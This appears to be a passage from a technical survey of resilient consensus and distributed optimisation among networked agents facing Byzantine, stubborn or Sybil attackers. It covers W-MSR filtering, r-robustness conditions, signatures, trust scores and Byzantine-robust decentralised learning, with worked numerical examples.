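Pirani and colleagues work through an example with six agents, whose starting values are 3, −1, 4, −4, 7 and 11. The fourth agent is hostile and alters its updates by −8 and then −12. The first agent sees only its own values and those of its three neighbours, but three separate paths reach it from each of the other two agents. Using the values it sees at the start and over the next two steps, it works out that only the fourth agent could be hostile, recovers all six starting values and correctly computes the sum of their squares, 212. The sixth agent has only two separate paths from the second. It cannot tell whether the fourth or the fifth agent is hostile, because either could have produced the values it sees, given different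 starting values.

With this method, a stubborn agent gains no extra influence by refusing to move. In the example with two normal agents at 0 and a stubborn agent at 10, the normal agents recover the values 0, 0 and 10 and average them to get 3.33. To bring the agreed value to 10, the stubborn agent would have to claim a starting value of 30.

Identifying hostile agents this way requires every agent to know the whole network and all the weights, and to do a great deal of computation. In a network of 100 agents, an observer looking for five hostile ones has about 72 million possible sets of suspects, and it may have to solve a system of equations for each. Pirani and colleagues think this may be infeasible in large networks, and Liao and colleagues call it impractical to identify every attack in such systems. In much later work, normal agents therefore discard extreme values, as in the W-MSR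 rule, instead of trying to identify hostile agents.

The history method has no central controller, but it requires every agent to know the layout of the whole network. Someone must supply that map and update it when links change. Pasqualetti and colleagues offer a method that takes less computation and needs only local knowledge, because it exploits weak connections between parts of the network. It can identify only agents whose deviations exceed a threshold, so an attacker can make smaller changes without being identified.

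### Signed messages

The three-agent impossibility depends on an agent being able to misreport what another has said, which digital signatures prevent. Lamport and colleagues assume that nobody can forge a normal agent's signature or alter a signed message undetected, and that anyone can check whether a signature is genuine.

If C now sends a signed 10 to A and a signed 30 to B, each passes its copy to the other. Both then hold two conflicting messages that only C could have signed, so they know C is hostile and can apply the same default. If C is normal, B cannot claim that C sent 30, because it has no such message with C's signature.

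With signatures, agreement is possible with any number of hostile agents and no longer requires 2F + 1 separate paths. A single path of normal agents can carry a signed message intact, so the network only has to stay connected after the hostile agents are removed. A ring can tolerate one Byzantine agent, since the others still form a line. The procedure still takes at least F + 1 rounds, because Dolev and Strong's lower bound applies with or without signatures.

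The summary that accompanies Pease and colleagues' paper online gives a stricter requirement of 2F + 1 agents for F faults when agents use signatures. The larger number matters if the agents then vote or take a median. Signatures guarantee that all normal agents hold the same list of values, but if most of those values come from hostile agents, the result will still be the attacker's answer. With at least 2F + 1 agents, the median lies within the range of the normal agents' values.

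A signature shows who sent a value, not whether it is correct. A stubborn agent can sign 10 at every step, and an agent with a false starting value can sign that too. Lamport and colleagues similarly note that when a sensor is faulty, the processors will all agree to use its meaningless reading. An attacker that takes over an agent probably also gains its signing key. Old messages also remain validly signed, so agents that exchange values repeatedly must number their messages to stop an attacker from resending old ones.

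For this to work, every agent must know which key belongs to which member. An operator can distribute the keys before deployment and then withdraw. This reintroduces a central authority for setup and whenever an agent joins or loses its key, but the agents still make decisions without it.

### Trusted agents

An operator can also protect a few agents so well that the others can trust them to be honest. These trusted agents make a sparse network behave like a denser one. The 2F + 1 paths are necessary because an attacker might take over the agents that connect two parts of the network. It cannot take over a trusted agent, so a single path through only trusted agents is as good as any number of ordinary paths.

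If the trusted agents form a connected group and every other agent has a neighbour in that group, all normal agents can reach the same value despite any number of hostile ones. The trusted agents average among themselves, and the others copy a trusted neighbour. However, the result leaves out the other agents' information, and if the trusted agents accept values from outside the group, they also accept false ones.

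How much relying on trusted agents centralises the system depends on the network. If one agent has links to all the others, trusting that agent is enough, but it then effectively acts as a central controller, and its failure would stop the scheme. In a ring of ten agents, a connected trusted group that neighbours everyone else needs eight members, so the operator avoids a single point of failure but has to secure almost the entire system.

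### Evidence from physical signals

Agents that communicate by radio can gather evidence about a sender from the signal itself. Stephanie Gil and colleagues developed this approach for teams of robots, using the pattern of directions from which a transmission arrives. If one robot pretends to be five, the five identities will tend to produce the same pattern because they all transmit from the same place.

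In *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems*, Yemini, Nedić, Goldsmith and Gil (2022) combine many trust scores because a single score is unreliable. At each step, an agent obtains a noisy score between 0 and 1 for each neighbour. The scores average more than 1/2 for a normal neighbour and less than 1/2 for a hostile one. The agent subtracts 1/2 from each score, keeps a running total for each neighbour, and includes a neighbour in its average only while that neighbour's total is not negative.

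If the scores are independent and average 0.6 for normal neighbours and 0.4 for hostile ones, the chance of misjudging a given neighbour after T scores is at most exp(−0.02T), by a standard bound. This limit is about 13.5 per cent after 100 scores and less than 0.005 per cent after 500. From some point on, every agent classifies all its neighbours correctly.

This can work even if most agents are hostile, because each agent judges each neighbour on direct evidence rather than by vote. The normal agents must still form a connected network after excluding the hostile ones. The attacker must also be unable to raise its own scores above 1/2 on average, which is the assumption most open to doubt. A direction pattern can expose a robot that pretends to be several, but it would not expose a hijacked robot that sends false values from its own radio.

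Hostile values that enter the average before the agents have classified their neighbours also leave a lasting effect. In Yemini and colleagues' model, the agents reduce it by collecting scores for a while before they start averaging, and the likely error falls exponentially with the waiting time. *Trustworthy Distributed Average Consensus based on Locally Assessed Trust Evaluations* (2023) describes a method that removes the effect. Once a hostile agent's normal neighbours have identified it, they cancel all its influence, including its past influence, so the normal agents can reach the exact average of their own starting values.

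Trust scores need the least central control of these remedies, because nobody has to issue keys or choose trusted members and each agent uses only its own measurements. But the designer must know in advance that the scores will distinguish honest agents from hostile ones in the conditions where the system will operate.

### One attacker with many names

Every limit based on F assumes that the agents can count one another. Nine normal agents can withstand four hostile ones without signatures, because the total of 13 is more than three times four. If a single hostile computer can join under five names, the normal agents see 14 members, five of them hostile, and the guarantee no longer holds. Dolev's method for networks of unknown layout also assumes that every agent knows the list of members. An attacker on that list under several names could send false copies that appear to have followed separate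 routes.

John Douceur (2002) named this the *Sybil attack* in a paper of that title. He considers agents that know one another only through the messages they exchange. They can test whether two names belong to different computers only by asking them to do something that one computer could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. The test must be easy enough for the weakest honest agent to pass, so an attacker with ten times that agent's resources can pass as ten agents. If the agents test newcomers at different times, the attacker can reuse its resources and create as many identities as it likes.

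The agents might instead accept anyone whom a certain number of existing members vouch for. But once an attacker has that many identities, the attacker can use them to vouch for any number of new ones. Douceur concludes that without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the members' resources are and how closely they coordinate their tests. Signatures help only if somebody has checked who holds each key, since an attacker can otherwise create a new key for each false name.

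Douceur's argument is about messages, so it doesn't cover the direction patterns of radio signals, which are physical evidence. An attacker can easily open ten accounts, but needs more equipment to transmit from ten places at once. Fixed wiring provides similar protection. Lamport and colleagues' procedure without signatures assumes that a receiver always knows who sent a message, which they say means fixed lines between the processors in practice. Whoever installs those lines decides which machines are members, and so acts as Douceur's authority before the system starts running.

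## Filtering out extreme neighbours and the networks this requires

An agent can protect itself without finding out who is hostile. It ignores the neighbours that currently report the most extreme values, whoever they are, and averages the rest. W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced) is a widely used rule of this kind, and LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, worked out which networks it protects. At every step, each normal agent does the following:

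1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Among the values above its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. Among the values below its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It moves to a weighted average of its own value and the values that remain.

If an agent at 5 has neighbours at 4, 6 and 100, and F = 1, it discards 4 and 100 and, with equal weights, moves to 5.5. A plain average would have moved it to 28.75. The discarded 4 may have come from an honest neighbour, but the agent doesn't need a map of the network, signatures or a record of past messages. Similar rules from the 1980s always dropped the F highest and F lowest values, even if one was the agent's own, whereas W-MSR keeps the agent's own value because the agent knows it didn't come from an adversary.

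No normal agent can leave the range of the normal agents' current values. A value above this range could survive the filter only if the agent had discarded F others at least as high. The surviving value and the F discarded ones would all have to come from hostile neighbours, so the agent would have F + 1 of them, one more than the assumed limit. This argument holds on any network, but only if no normal agent has more than F hostile neighbours. If the agent at 5 had a second hostile neighbour at 100, it would keep one of the two hostile values and move to 37.

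### Where the agents settle

Staying in range does not guarantee that the agents find the true average, even when all of them are honest. Suppose four fully linked agents start at 0, 0, 0 and 10, with F = 1. The three at 0 always discard the fourth agent's value, so all four end up at 0 instead of the average, 2.5. If the agent at 10 was the only sensor close to a fire, the filter has removed the most important reading.

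An attacker can also bias the result with a value inside the normal agents' range. If four normal agents start at 0, 4, 6 and 10, a stubborn agent stays at 9, and every pair is linked, plain averaging would bring them all to 9. With W-MSR and equal weights, the normal agents move to 4.75, 6.33, 6.33 and 7.25 after one step and settle at about 6.6. Without the stubborn agent, they would have settled at 5.

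LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 14 agents with starting values between 0 and 1, where the hostile agent was the one with the most neighbours. Under plain averaging, it pulled the others out of that range and kept them from agreeing, while under W-MSR they agreed on a value within the range. LeBlanc and colleagues add that the hostile agent could still have brought them to any value in the range by starting at that value and keeping it. This is consistent with the guarantee, but it doesn't happen on every network. In the example with the stubborn agent at 9, all the normal agents are below 9 after one step, and from then on they all discard its value.

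### Why a well-connected network can stall

Filtering can also stop honest agents from ever agreeing. Suppose there are two groups of four agents, A1 to A4 and B1 to B4. Every pair inside a group is linked, and each A agent is also linked to the B agent with the same number. The A agents start at 0, the B agents start at 1, and F = 1. Each A agent has three neighbours at 0 and one at 1, so it discards the 1 and stays at 0. Each B agent likewise discards its single 0 and stays at 1. No agent ever changes its value, even though none is hostile and plain averaging would have brought them all to 0.5.

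This network has connectivity 4, which is more than the history method needs to identify one malicious agent. Pirani and colleagues use the same design with groups of any size to show that connectivity can be as high as n/2 while W-MSR still fails. A ring also stalls if one half starts at 0 and the other at 1, because each agent at a border discards the value of its only neighbour from the other half.

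A larger F therefore has drawbacks as well as benefits. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022), which applies W-MSR to teams of robots, points out that a robot with few neighbours may discard all of them at every step, even if no robot is hostile.

### Two measures of robustness

The two groups stall because no agent has enough neighbours in the other group. LeBlanc and colleagues rule this out by requiring the network to be *r-robust*, which means that for any two disjoint, non-empty groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside that group. The two groups need not include every agent. In the example, each agent has just one neighbour in the other group, so the network is only 1-robust. With F = 1, some agent needs two outside neighbours so that it still uses one outside value after discarding the other.

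One such agent may not be enough, because the attacker can take it over. Suppose A2's link to B2 is moved to A1. A1 now has two neighbours in the other group, and the network is 2-robust. If every agent is honest, A1 discards one of the two 1s it sees and keeps the other, so its value begins to rise and the other A agents follow. Each B agent still sees at most one lower value and never moves, so all eight agents end up at 1. But if A1 is hostile and stays at 0, no normal agent has more than one neighbour in the other group, so the groups remain at 0 and 1 forever.

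*(r, s)-robustness* guards against this by counting how many agents have enough outside neighbours. For any two disjoint, non-empty groups, at least one of these must hold:

- every member of the first group has r or more neighbours outside it;
- every member of the second group has r or more neighbours outside it;
- the two groups together have at least s members with r or more neighbours outside their own group.

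With s = 1, (r, s)-robustness is the same as r-robustness. The altered network is 2-robust but not (2, 2)-robust, because A1 is the only member of either group with two outside neighbours.

An r-robust network always has connectivity of at least r, but a network can be highly connected without being very robust. LeBlanc and colleagues compare two small networks. One has connectivity 5 but is only 2-robust, while the other has connectivity 3 and is 3-robust.

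### Which networks withstand which attackers

The condition on the network depends on how many agents are hostile, where they are and whether they can tell different neighbours different things. LeBlanc and colleagues give these conditions for fixed networks:

| Hostile agents | Guarantees agreement | Necessary for the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| At most F malicious agents in total | (F + 1, F + 1)-robust | (F + 1, F + 1)-robust |
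| At most F malicious neighbours per normal agent | (2F + 1)-robust | (F + 1)-robust |
| Byzantine agents, under either limit | (F + 1)-robust after removing the hostile agents | The same |

The F-total condition is necessary because an attacker can prevent agreement in any network that fails it. Such a network contains two groups in which at most F members in total have F + 1 or more neighbours outside their own group, and each group has at least one member with fewer. The attacker takes over the members with F + 1 or more. One group starts at the lowest value and the other at the highest, everyone else starts in between, and the hostile agents never change their values. The remaining members of each group have at most F outside neighbours and discard all of those neighbours' values, so the two groups never agree.

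The proof that the condition is sufficient tracks the highest and lowest normal values. The highest can never rise and the lowest can never fall, so each approaches a limit. Suppose the limits differ. One group contains all the agents near or above the upper limit, and another contains all those near or below the lower limit. By (F + 1, F + 1)-robustness, some normal agent in one of the groups has at least F + 1 neighbours outside it. If that agent is in the upper group, it discards at most F of these neighbours' lower values, so it uses at least one, and its value falls far enough to take it out of the group. LeBlanc and colleagues narrow the groups slightly at each step so that no normal agent joins them. After at most as many steps as there are normal agents, one group has no normal members left. The highest normal value has then fallen below its own limit, or the lowest has risen above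 its limit, which is impossible.

Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues checked this theorem with the proof assistant Coq in *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022). The theorem held, but they had to supply several missing steps. For example, the published proof used only the third of the three robustness conditions and left readers to work out the other two. They also found the theorem's wording ambiguous. It means that some attack prevents agreement on a weaker network, not that every attack does.

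Under the F-local limit, the number of hostile agents can grow with the network, so no fixed number of well-placed agents is sure to include a normal one. LeBlanc and colleagues instead require a single agent to have more neighbours outside its group. If a normal agent has 2F + 1 such neighbours, up to F of them may be hostile and the agent may discard the values of F others, but at least one normal value from outside remains.

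This requirement cannot be lowered to 2F in general. For every F, LeBlanc and colleagues construct a 2F-robust network on which W-MSR fails. For F = 1 the network has ten agents, four of which form a fully linked centre. On one side, agents P and Q are linked to each other and to two of the central agents, and agent X receives values only from P and Q. The other side mirrors this, using the other two central agents. The attacker holds P at 0, X also starts at 0, and Q and the centre start at 5. X discards Q's 5 as the only higher value and never leaves 0. If the attacker also holds P's counterpart on the other side at 10, and X's counterpart starts at 10, X's counterpart never leaves 10. This happens even though no normal agent has more than one hostile neighbour.

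A Byzantine attacker can send high values to the high group and low values to the low group, so hostile neighbours never help the normal agents to agree. The condition therefore counts only links between normal agents, and the designer cannot know in advance which links those are. A network that is (2F + 1)-robust as a whole meets this condition, because removing the hostile agents removes at most F neighbours from each normal agent. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) also gives (2F + 1)-robustness as a sufficient condition for F Byzantine agents in total.

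In a fully linked network, W-MSR tolerates as many Byzantine agents as the more elaborate procedures do. Such a network of m agents is ⌈m/2⌉-robust, so removing F Byzantine agents from n leaves an (F + 1)-robust network exactly when n is at least 3F + 1. Pease and colleagues found the same limit for exact agreement.

### How many links this takes

This simple rule requires a network with more links. On a large ring where every agent has h neighbours on each side, connectivity is 2h, so h = 2 is enough to identify one malicious agent from the record. But the ring is at most h-robust, because an agent at the end of a long run of consecutive agents has only h neighbours outside it. The guarantee against one hostile neighbour requires (2F + 1)-robustness with F = 1, so h must be at least 3.

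Lee and Panagou (2024), in *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs*, prove that an r-robust network must have at least

3r(r − 1)/2

links, however many agents it has. The smallest possible r-robust network has 2r − 1 agents, and they show that r + 1 of these must all be linked to one another, which takes r(r + 1)/2 links. The other r − 2 agents form a group too small to leave the fully linked agents r neighbours outside their own group. One of the r − 2 must therefore have r links to the fully linked group. Move that agent across, and the same argument applies to those that remain, so each adds r links.

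The bound is exact for these smallest networks. To build one, the designer links r + 1 agents fully and connects each of the others to any r of them. Setting r = 2F + 1 gives the smallest networks that carry the guarantee against F hostile neighbours:

| F | Agents | Fewest links | Links if every pair is linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 30 | 36 |
| 5 | 21 | 165 | 210 |
| 10 | 41 | 630 | 820 |

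When a network has to be as robust as its size allows, even the sparsest design saves only about a quarter of the links. Lee and Panagou (2025) report in *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* that removing any link from this sparsest network lowers its robustness by at least one. If the network of nine agents lost a link, it would be at most 4-robust, and the guarantee would cover only one hostile neighbour instead of two.

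A large network needs a much smaller share of its possible links to protect against a few attackers than a small one does. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that an r-robust network stays r-robust when a new agent joins with links to any r existing members. Starting from the five agents with nine links, a designer could add 95 more agents with three links each. The resulting 100-agent network would have 294 links, about 6 per cent of the 4,950 possible, and would still be 3-robust. No 3-robust network of that size could have fewer than 150 links, because every agent needs at least three neighbours.

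It still matters which existing members the newcomers connect to. If all 95 connect to the same three agents, an attacker who takes over two of those three controls two neighbours of every newcomer, and a filter with F = 1 fails throughout the network. If the newcomers spread their links across more agents, the same two takeovers exceed the filter's limit for far fewer agents.

### Checking a network that already exists

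Testing an existing network for robustness is much harder than building a robust one. The obvious method checks every pair of disjoint groups of agents. The 14-agent network in LeBlanc and colleagues' simulation has about 2.4 million such pairs, and a 30-agent network has about 100 trillion. Lee and Panagou note that deciding whether a network is r-robust is coNP-complete. Anyone can quickly confirm that a given pair fails the test, but there is no known short proof that every pair passes.

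Quick bounds on robustness can help. By the link formula, 9-robustness needs at least 108 links, so a network with 100 is at most 8-robust, and the (2F + 1) guarantee can cover at most three hostile neighbours per agent. Robustness is also at least half the network's *algebraic connectivity*, which a computer can calculate quickly from the list of links. For the two groups of four joined one to one, the algebraic connectivity is 2, which correctly gives a robustness of at least 1. Lee and Panagou warn that such lower bounds are usually too loose to be very useful. A designer who expects to need a guarantee would do better to build the network by a method that ensures robustness.

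### Moving robots and failing links

Robots lose and gain links as they move, so a network may be robust at some steps and not at others. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that the normal agents still reach agreement if the gap between robust steps never exceeds some fixed length. Between those steps the agents may make no progress, but the filter keeps their values in range. In a simulation where about half the links were removed at random in nine of every ten steps, the normal agents still agreed, but more slowly.

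Pirani and colleagues describe a further relaxation for flocks of robots, in which the network need not be robust at any single step as long as the links that appear over a bounded period together form a (2F + 1)-robust network. The robots can meet this condition by taking turns to come within range of one another, as in a method for teams that patrol a perimeter.

An operator may want the robots to adopt a particular value instead of settling anywhere in their starting range. *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (2024) deals with teams in which designated leaders hold that value. The network must be *strongly* r-robust, meaning every group of followers has a member with at least r neighbours outside the group. If this holds with r = 2F + 1 at all times, normal followers reach the leaders' value even if each has up to F malicious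 neighbours. Because only leaders are outside the group of all followers, the team needs at least 2F + 1 leaders.

### Relaying values over several links

Agents can make up for missing links by passing on their neighbours' values. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) develops a version of the filter for agents that do this, assuming at most F malicious agents in the whole network.

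The two stalled groups of four show why relaying helps. A1 hears directly that B1 is at 1. If the agents also relay values, A1 hears through A2, A3 and A4 that B2, B3 and B4 are at 1 too. The four reports arrive by separate routes, so one hostile agent could have forged only one of them. A1 can discard a forged report and still have others that move it towards 1. The B agents move towards 0 for the same reason, and the stalemate ends.

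In exchange, the agents send more messages and have to track the route each value took. Lee and Panagou point out that relayed messages, trusted agents and changing networks all reduce how robust the network must be, but none of them removes the requirement entirely.

### Attackers that move between agents

The guarantees for W-MSR allow the links to change, but they assume that the same agents remain hostile throughout. An attacker that moves from one agent to another leaves false values behind, which can push the normal agents' values outside their initial range.

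Suppose six fully linked agents, A to F, are all at 0, and each discards one value on either side. The attacker takes over A and sets its value to 1,000. The other five discard this value and stay at 0. Before the next step, the attacker leaves A and takes over B, which also reports 1,000. A follows the rule again but still holds 1,000. C sees two neighbours at 1,000, discards one and moves to 200. An honest agent is now far outside the original range, even though only one agent was hostile at any time.

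Discarding two values on each side would protect C at this step. It would not repair A, because W-MSR always keeps the agent's own value. This rule protects an agent's honest information when the attacker stays in one place, but here it preserves the false value that the attacker left in A. If A's value is still high when the attacker moves again, the other agents will face three false values instead of two. To recover, A would also have to notice that it had been taken over and replace its value with a filtered average of its neighbours' values.

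### Positions and other quantities with several components

A robot's position has two or three coordinates, so positions can't be sorted from lowest to highest as single numbers can. The simplest solution is to run W-MSR on each coordinate separately. This keeps the normal robots inside the smallest axis-aligned box around their starting positions, but not necessarily inside the area between those positions. If three normal robots start at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), the box includes (9, 9), which is well outside the triangle they form. This matters if only the triangle is known to be free of obstacles.

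Pirani and colleagues describe a stricter method in which each robot moves towards a point that must lie among the normal positions, whichever F of the reported positions are false. In d dimensions, such a point is certain to exist only if the robot has at least

(F + 1)(d + 1)

positions to work with. For F = 1, that is six in the plane and eight in space. Finding the point is also slow, and a faster approximate method tolerates fewer attackers. With 12 positions in the plane, a safe point exists for up to three false ones, but the fast method can guarantee to find one only for up to two.

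## Attacks on distributed optimisation and learning

In *distributed optimisation*, each agent i has a private cost function fᵢ(x), which gives its cost for a shared choice x. The group looks for the x with the lowest total cost. For example, several warehouses might look for the best site for a shared depot, each knowing only its own delivery costs.

The standard method adds one term to repeated averaging. At each step, agent i computes a weighted average aᵢ(t) of its own value and its neighbours' values, and then moves a little way downhill on its own cost:

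xᵢ(t + 1) = aᵢ(t) − s(t) × fᵢ′(aᵢ(t))

Here, fᵢ′ is the slope of the agent's cost and s(t) is the step size. Averaging keeps the agents' estimates close together, and the slopes bring in their private information. The step sizes must shrink towards zero so that the agents can settle, but slowly enough that their sum grows without bound, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With suitable weights and convex (bowl-shaped) costs, honest agents in a connected network all reach the minimum of the total cost.

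### One false cost

Suppose four agents have quadratic costs that are lowest at 2, 4, 6 and 8. If the fourth agent claims that its own cost is lowest at 28, the total changes as follows:

(x − 2)² + (x − 4)² + (x − 6)² + (x − 8)² is lowest at x = 20/4 = 5

(x − 2)² + (x − 4)² + (x − 6)² + (x − 28)² is lowest at x = 40/4 = 10

With quadratic costs of this kind, the best choice is the average of the agents' preferred points, so a false cost works like a false starting value in plain averaging. To bring the group to any point z, the fourth agent claims a cost that is lowest at 4z − 12.

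An attacker can also keep its value fixed. *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes* (Sundaram and Gharesifard, 2016) proves that one such stubborn agent, if its value can reach everyone, brings all the others to that value, whatever their cost functions. The honest agents' gradients counteract this effect, but less so as the step size shrinks. Suppose an honest agent with cost x² gives equal weight to its own value and to a stubborn neighbour's value of 10. It would settle at about 6.7 with a constant step size of 0.1 and at about 9.6 with 0.01, approaching 10 as the step size goes to zero.

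### Exactness against resilience

Other agents might notice a neighbour that never moves, but they cannot detect a plausible false cost. Sundaram and Gharesifard use this to prove that if an algorithm always finds the exact optimum when all agents are honest, then one hostile agent can make it produce any value and remain undetected.

The attacker picks a target and adds up the slopes of the other agents' cost functions at that point. It then claims a convex cost function whose slope there is equal and opposite to that sum, which makes the target the minimum of the total cost. It follows the algorithm using this function, so it sends the same messages as an honest agent with that cost function would. Since the algorithm must find the optimum for that honest agent, it must also produce the attacker's target.

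The attacker in this proof knows everyone's private cost. An attacker that knew less could still push the result in its preferred direction, but might miss the exact target. The attacker in the proof can also claim a cost as steep as it needs. If every agent knew in advance that no honest cost has a slope above 1, a single false cost could shift the result much less. For example, three honest agents with costs |x − 2|, |x − 4| and |x − 6| have their joint optimum at 4. A fourth agent that claims |x − 100| makes every point from 4 to 6 optimal but cannot move the optimum beyond 6. Such a limit does not stop a stubborn agent from controlling the standard method, because that attack relies on the averaging and not on a false cost.

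Su and Vaidya (2015), in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, aim instead to minimise the total cost of the honest agents alone. They prove that no algorithm can always do this if even one agent may be Byzantine. The example with four agents shows the difficulty. If the agent claiming 28 is honest, the right answer is 10. If it is hostile, the right answer is 4, the average of the other three preferred points, but the messages may be identical in both cases.

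Su and Vaidya therefore accept the optimum of a weighted sum of the honest agents' costs, and ask how many of those agents can have a weight above zero. With up to F Byzantine agents, the most that any algorithm can guarantee is the number of honest agents minus F. Su and Vaidya reach this number in fully connected networks with more than 3F agents. In their first algorithm, the agents share complete descriptions of their costs through a Byzantine agreement procedure. They then find a point where the slopes add up to zero after dropping the F largest positive slopes and the F most negative ones. With claims of 2, 4, 6 and 28 and F = 1, that point is 5. If the fourth agent is hostile, the result gives equal weight to the honest agents at 4 and 6 and none to the one at 2. The agents also lose their privacy, because each learns every other agent's cost.

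### What filtering guarantees instead

Sundaram and Gharesifard's own defence keeps the agents' cost functions private. Each agent filters its neighbours' values as in W-MSR, averages those that remain with its own, and then takes a gradient step on its own cost. The honest agents reach consensus under the same robustness conditions as with W-MSR alone, and their values end up between the lowest and highest minimisers of their individual costs. Their gradients pull them into this range even if they start outside it, whereas in plain averaging the safe range depends on where they start.

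The agents may still never settle. Sundaram and Gharesifard give an example with five agents, all linked to each other, in which three prefer 0, one prefers 9, and the fifth is hostile. While the hostile agent copies the three, they discard the fourth agent's value as too high, and all the honest agents drift towards 0. When the hostile agent instead reports a value above the fourth agent's, the three discard the hostile value and use the fourth agent's, so the group drifts upwards. By alternating between these two reports, the hostile agent keeps the honest agents moving back and forth forever, although they stay in agreement and within the safe range.

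The guarantee can also worsen the result when nobody attacks. Suppose 75 agents are all linked to one another, and each of another 25 agents is linked to three of the 75, with no two sharing a neighbour. This network is 3-robust, which is enough for F = 1. If the 75 prefer 0 and the 25 prefer 20, with quadratic costs, the optimum is 5. But each of the 75 has only one neighbour among the 25, so all 25 could be hostile without exceeding the F-local limit, and the only safe result would then be 0. Any algorithm that guarantees a result in the safe range must therefore return 0 even when all 100 agents are honest, which raises the average cost from 75 to 100.

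In general, the loss depends on the largest group of agents that could all be hostile under the F-local limit. Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that finding the size of this group is NP-hard, so a designer may not be able to calculate the loss for a large network.

### When the agents' costs overlap

Honest agents can recover the exact optimum if their cost functions contain enough redundant information. Suppose four sensors are locating an object in a plane, and one of them may be hostile. Each knows only a line on which the object lies, and no two lines are parallel. The three honest lines cross at the object. Any point where three of the four reported lines meet lies on at least two honest lines, which cross only at the object. A false line therefore cannot create a second such point.

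The general condition is *2F-redundancy*. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) describes it as the requirement that the summed costs of any n − 2F honest agents are lowest at the same points. In the example, n − 2F is 2, and any two honest lines are enough to find the object. The agents can count on only n − F consistent reports, because F agents may be hostile. Up to F of those reports may also be false, which leaves only n − 2F that are sure to be honest.

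*Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) presents this redundancy condition as necessary and sufficient for finding the exact optimum of the honest agents' costs. This is consistent with the impossibility results, which allow the costs to be unrelated. With redundancy, a false cost has to be consistent with the honest ones, which makes it harmless. Su and Vaidya had explored a similar idea in the second part of their report, where each agent's cost is a mixture of a few shared functions.

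Noise weakens this guarantee because the three honest lines no longer meet at one point if each sensor's line is slightly off. A looser condition then requires the joint optimum of any n − 2F honest agents to be within ε of the true one, and the agents can expect only an approximate answer.

Without a server, redundancy alone is not always enough. The method in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (2020) reaches the exact optimum only if a further margin, calculated from the problem, is positive. *Byzantine fault-tolerant distributed set intersection with redundancy* (2024) also proves that a second condition is necessary in general networks.

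### Training a model without a server

Machine learning is now a common use of distributed optimisation. Here x is the list of a model's parameters, perhaps millions of them, and an agent's cost is the model's error on that agent's own data. The agents train a shared model by exchanging parameters instead of data. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) points out that 2F-redundancy holds automatically if all the agents draw their data from the same source. It is not guaranteed when the agents are hospitals with different patients or phones with different owners.

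The strictest form of safety keeps the honest agents' parameters within the convex hull of their starting points. This is impractical for models with many parameters, because the number of agents required grows with the number of parameters. To guarantee it by repeated exchange, a network with d parameters and up to F hostile agents needs at least (d + 2)F + 1 agents. With a million parameters and one hostile agent, that is 1,000,003 agents.

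Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, therefore use a different standard. Communication must reduce the honest agents' average squared distance from the mean of their starting values. In this field, *gossip* means repeated averaging between neighbours.

The choice of standard affects the comparison with a central server. If the result only has to stay within the range of the honest participants' values, an honest server that takes the median of one number from each participant can tolerate just under half of them being hostile. Under the same standard, a fully linked network without a server can tolerate just under a third.

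By Gaucher and colleagues' standard, however, a third is also the limit with a server. Suppose three of nine participants are hostile, and the server receives six 0s and three 10s. If the 10s are hostile, the honest participants already agree on 0, so the server must return 0. If three of the 0s are hostile, the honest values are three 0s and three 10s, with a mean of 5. The server cannot distinguish the two cases, so it must return 0 in the second as well, which leaves every honest participant 5 away from the mean, as far as before.

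The server's advantage is greater when the alternative is a sparse network. Gaucher and colleagues measure sparseness by the algebraic connectivity of the honest part of the network, μ₂. This is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the matrix with each agent's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for each link. Let b be the largest number of hostile neighbours that any honest agent has. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on all networks with given values of μ₂ and b unless

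2b < μ₂.

They also give a practical rule that works whenever 4b < μ₂. In a fully linked network, μ₂ equals the number of honest agents, so the first condition allows just under a third of all agents to be hostile and the second just under a fifth. For 26 honest agents, the two conditions allow the following numbers of hostile neighbours:

| Links between the 26 honest agents | μ₂ | Upper limit for any algorithm | Covered by the practical rule |
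|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair linked | 26 | 12 | 6 |
| Two groups of 13, with many links between them | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| Two groups of 13, joined one to one | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is a network from Gaucher and colleagues' experiments. The third shows why links inside a group don't help. Two groups of 500 agents, each fully linked internally and joined to the other one to one, still have a μ₂ of 2. Suppose the attacker controls a third group of 500, joined one to one to each of the others. Every honest agent has 500 honest neighbours and one hostile one, but no algorithm can solve the problem the honest groups face, because it is the problem of three agents, one of which is hostile, with a group in place of each agent.

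Gaucher and colleagues stress that algorithms may still work on particular networks when the number of hostile neighbours exceeds the limit, and that other measures of a network might reveal this.

### Clipping instead of discarding

In the practical rule, each agent takes the differences between its neighbours' parameters and its own, shortens any that are longer than the 2b-th longest to that length, and moves by a fixed fraction of their sum. For example, with b = 1, an agent at 0 whose neighbours are at 1, 2, 3 and 100 shortens the difference of 100 to 3. This reduces the sum from 106 to 9. The hostile neighbour at 100 still influences the agent, but no more than the neighbour at 3 does.

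Clipping can stall, just as filtering does. In the earlier example, two groups of four agents are joined one to one, with one group at 0 and the other at 1. Every agent clips its only non-zero difference to 0, so no agent changes its value.

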